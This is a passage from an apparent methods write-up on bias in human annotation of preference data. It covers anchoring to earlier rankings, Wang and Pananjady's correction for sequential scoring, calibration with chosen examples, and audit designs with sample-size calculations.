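Correlated errors limit the effective number of raters, and a shared anchor also shifts the answer on which they converge. In the example with d = 0.4, about 60% of people would choose A on a fresh reading and 46% do so after seeing the ranking. Adding annotators reduces the chance error in the estimated share but leaves the gap of 14 percentage points. The typical (root-mean-square) error, in percentage points, is:

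| Annotators | Fresh labels | Labels with a shared anchor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 21.9 | 26.2 |
| 13 | 13.6 | 19.6 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 14.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 13.9 |

Thirteen fresh annotators estimate the share better than any number of anchored ones. A team with a fixed budget should therefore prioritise fresh labels over a larger number of labels, at least where it suspects an anchor this strong.

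### Correcting scores for what came before

Wang and Pananjady study a different problem, in which one person scores items in sequence, cannot go back, and does not know what is still to come. They assume that the person scores each item relative to the others. Let r be the place of the t-th item among the first t items, counting from the worst. The score is then

$$y_t = \frac{r}{t+1} + \text{error}$$

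The first item always scores about 1/2, because there is nothing to compare it with. The second scores 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better. In general, an item that ranks r from the bottom among the t items seen so far scores r/(t + 1). If the items arrive in random order, this score is the estimate of the item's final standing with the smallest expected squared error. Final standing is the item's rank among all the items, divided by one more than the number of items.

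Sensible scores can nevertheless produce a wrong ranking. Take five items whose true ranks, from worst to best, are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2 in order of appearance:

| Item | True rank | Place so far | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| Second | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Third | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 |
| Fourth | 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| Fifth | 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.33 |

Sorting by score puts the fifth item at the bottom, although the first item is worse. Wang and Pananjady's algorithm instead rebuilds the ranking one item at a time. It inserts the t-th item at the place r for which r/(t + 1) is closest to the item's score. For the fifth item, 0.33 × 6 is about 2, so it goes second from the bottom, just above the first item, and the ranking is correct.

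Without errors in the scores, the algorithm always recovers the true ranking. Sorting by raw scores can misplace items by a fixed fraction of the list on average, however long the list is. If the errors never exceed δ and the items arrive in random order, the algorithm's average misplacement, as a fraction of the list, is at most a constant times δ. Wang and Pananjady prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor when the list is long enough. The expected error at any single position is at most a constant times δ log n for n items, so the error is not concentrated in early items. It is when sorting by raw scores, because the first item gets a middling score whatever its quality.

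Three experiments on the crowdsourcing site Prolific tested the assumptions. Workers saw circles one at a time and judged which tenth of the whole set each circle's size fell in. In the first experiment, 240 workers saw five circles in every possible order. They gave cautious scores early and more extreme ones later.

In the second, 50 workers scored ten circles, the last five of which were large for everyone. The scores showed a contrast effect, with the large circles averaging 8.99 out of 10 among workers who had first seen five small circles and 6.78 among those who had already seen the same five large ones.

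In the third experiment, 50 of the 100 workers saw the circles in the order shown in the table. Only 10 of them gave the last circle a higher score than the first, although the last was larger. At the end, 25 of the 50 correctly remembered that the last circle was larger, but 16 of those 25 had still scored the two inconsistently. The other 50 workers saw the first and last circles swapped, and 49 of them scored the two in the right order.

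The algorithm had mixed results on these data. In the first experiment it overcorrected and did worse than the raw scores, because real workers already had some idea of how large a circle on a screen can be. Wang and Pananjady model this knowledge as n₀ imaginary earlier items, which changes the denominator to n₀ + t + 1 and weakens the correction. With n₀ set to 5 or 10, the algorithm did better than the raw scores in the second experiment, and several settings did better in the third. But the researchers could see which settings worked because they knew the true sizes. An annotation team would have to estimate n₀ from items of known quality, or choose the value that makes two annotators' corrected rankings agree best.

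The method takes very little computation, but it suits few preference datasets. It needs scores, so it could apply only where annotators score outputs before comparing them. For someone who has read thousands of answers, n₀ is very large and the correction nearly vanishes. Wang and Pananjady recommend using the method to prompt a second look, not to replace the scores. They also state that their model ignores anchoring to earlier items. Because the algorithm uses only the scores, it would not correct for the influence of an earlier ranking.

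### Starting with chosen examples

A team can also try to prevent the early drift. In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (AAAI 2024), Toker, Sarne and Schler had annotators score three selected product reviews before the 15 that counted. Annotators rated how positive each review was from 1 to 5. The true score was the average from more than 120 people who had each seen the reviews in a random order. The 17 experiments involved 1,640 annotators in total.

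Without examples, the average error was 19% larger on the first five reviews than on the last five. Very positive reviews at the start lowered later scores and very negative ones raised them, another contrast effect. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict from the first three reviews whether an annotator would make large errors. It was right only 61% of the time, but they could draw usable rules from it. The first example should not be extreme, the second should be very negative and the third should be close to neutral. People should also largely agree about the second and third.

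| Reviews | No examples | Random examples | Chosen examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food, first set | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Food, second set | 0.44 | – | 0.34 |
| Hotels | 0.21 | – | 0.16 |

These figures appear to exclude the error that whole-number scores make unavoidable, since the hotel figures are below that minimum of 0.25. For the first food set the minimum is about 0.19, so the total error fell from roughly 0.77 to 0.66, or 14%. The rules came from food reviews and also worked for hotels, so they are less likely to have merely fit quirks of the first set.

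Three extra labels for every 15 add 20% to the work, but three before a session of 150 would add only 2%. The benefit would probably shrink too, because annotators without examples also improved as they worked. If everyone gets the same examples, any distortion the examples cause is shared by all annotators. Using several equivalent sets would avoid this. The examples do not reduce the influence of an earlier ranking of the outputs being judged.

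### Auditing the anchor itself

A team that suspects anchoring can measure it on its own annotators. It collects pairs for which it knows the better output, attaches an earlier score that favours the worse one, and shows this score on a random half of the pairs. If 60% of annotators choose the better output when the score is hidden, an anchoring weight of 0.1 reduces this to 0.9 × 60%, or 54%. To detect such a fall four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, each half needs

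$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.54 \times 0.46)}{0.06^2} \approx 1{,}060$$

comparisons. Tossing a coin to decide which output the ranking favours needs only about 400 per group, because the two groups then see rankings that pull in opposite directions and the expected difference is 10 points instead of 6.

The two shares then give the estimate:

$$\hat\lambda = 1 - \frac{p_{\text{shown}}}{p_{\text{hidden}}} = 1 - \frac{0.54}{0.60} = 0.10$$

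With 1,060 comparisons in each half, the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.17. It is wider if each annotator labels many pairs and some annotators follow scores much more than others.

This calculation requires the team to know which output each score favoured. Suppose the team used real earlier scores, which are right in a share c of cases, and measured only accuracy. If the scores' mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' own, showing the scores changes accuracy by λ(c − p), where p is the annotators' accuracy without them. When c equals p, the change is zero for any λ, so the audit would detect no anchoring even if every annotator copied the score.

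A team that wants to use real scores should therefore record them and compare how often annotators agree with them when they are hidden and when they are shown. If agreement is 60% with the score hidden and 68% with it shown, λ is 0.08/0.40, or 0.20. Some of that effect may be annotators making sensible use of a good score, and the team can rule this out only by showing scores that annotators know to be random.

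The team also needs to randomise which pairs show the score. If annotators or managers choose, the audit has the same weakness as the mammogram data, where centres that hid opinions already differed in other ways. The half labelled with scores hidden can go straight into the training set, so the added expense is the other 1,060 comparisons, which the team should discard if the scores shown were false.

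Once a team has an estimate of λ, it can try to undo the anchoring. If a share p′ of annotators chose an output that the earlier ranking favoured, the share on a fresh reading would have been

$$p = \frac{p' - \lambda}{1 - \lambda}$$

For an output that the ranking opposed, the formula is p′/(1 − λ). *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) applies the first formula to image labels, where annotators accept or reject a category the system proposes. It measures the bias by comparing these labels with labels from annotators who saw no proposal.

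In the audit example, the second formula turns 54% back into 60%, but it gives 56% and 65% at the two ends of the interval for λ. An audit large enough to detect anchoring can therefore be too small to correct it well, and halving the width of the interval takes four times as many comparisons. The correction also assumes the same λ for every pair, but anchors may well have more influence on close calls.

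### Which errors each design addresses

| Design | Random mistakes | Favouring one side | Influence of previous items | Shared earlier ranking | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced left-right order, with b in the fit | No effect | Removes it | No effect | No effect | Almost none |
| Different item order for each annotator | No effect | No effect | Turns it into random error | No effect | Almost none |
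| Independent raters with fresh labels | Fewer with each label | Remains unless order is balanced | Remains unless item order varies | Avoids it if nobody has seen the ranking | A full reading per label |
| Review of an earlier label | Catches some | Remains unless order is balanced | Remains | Adds another anchor | Often less than a fresh label |
| Wang and Pananjady's algorithm | No effect | No effect | Corrects a shifting scale, with a risk of overcorrection | No effect | Items of known quality to set n₀ |
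| Chosen examples first | No effect | No effect | Reduces it, mainly early on | No effect | A few labels per session |
| Audit with random or known scores | No effect | No effect | No effect | Measures it and allows a rough correction | About 1,060 unusable labels if the scores are false |
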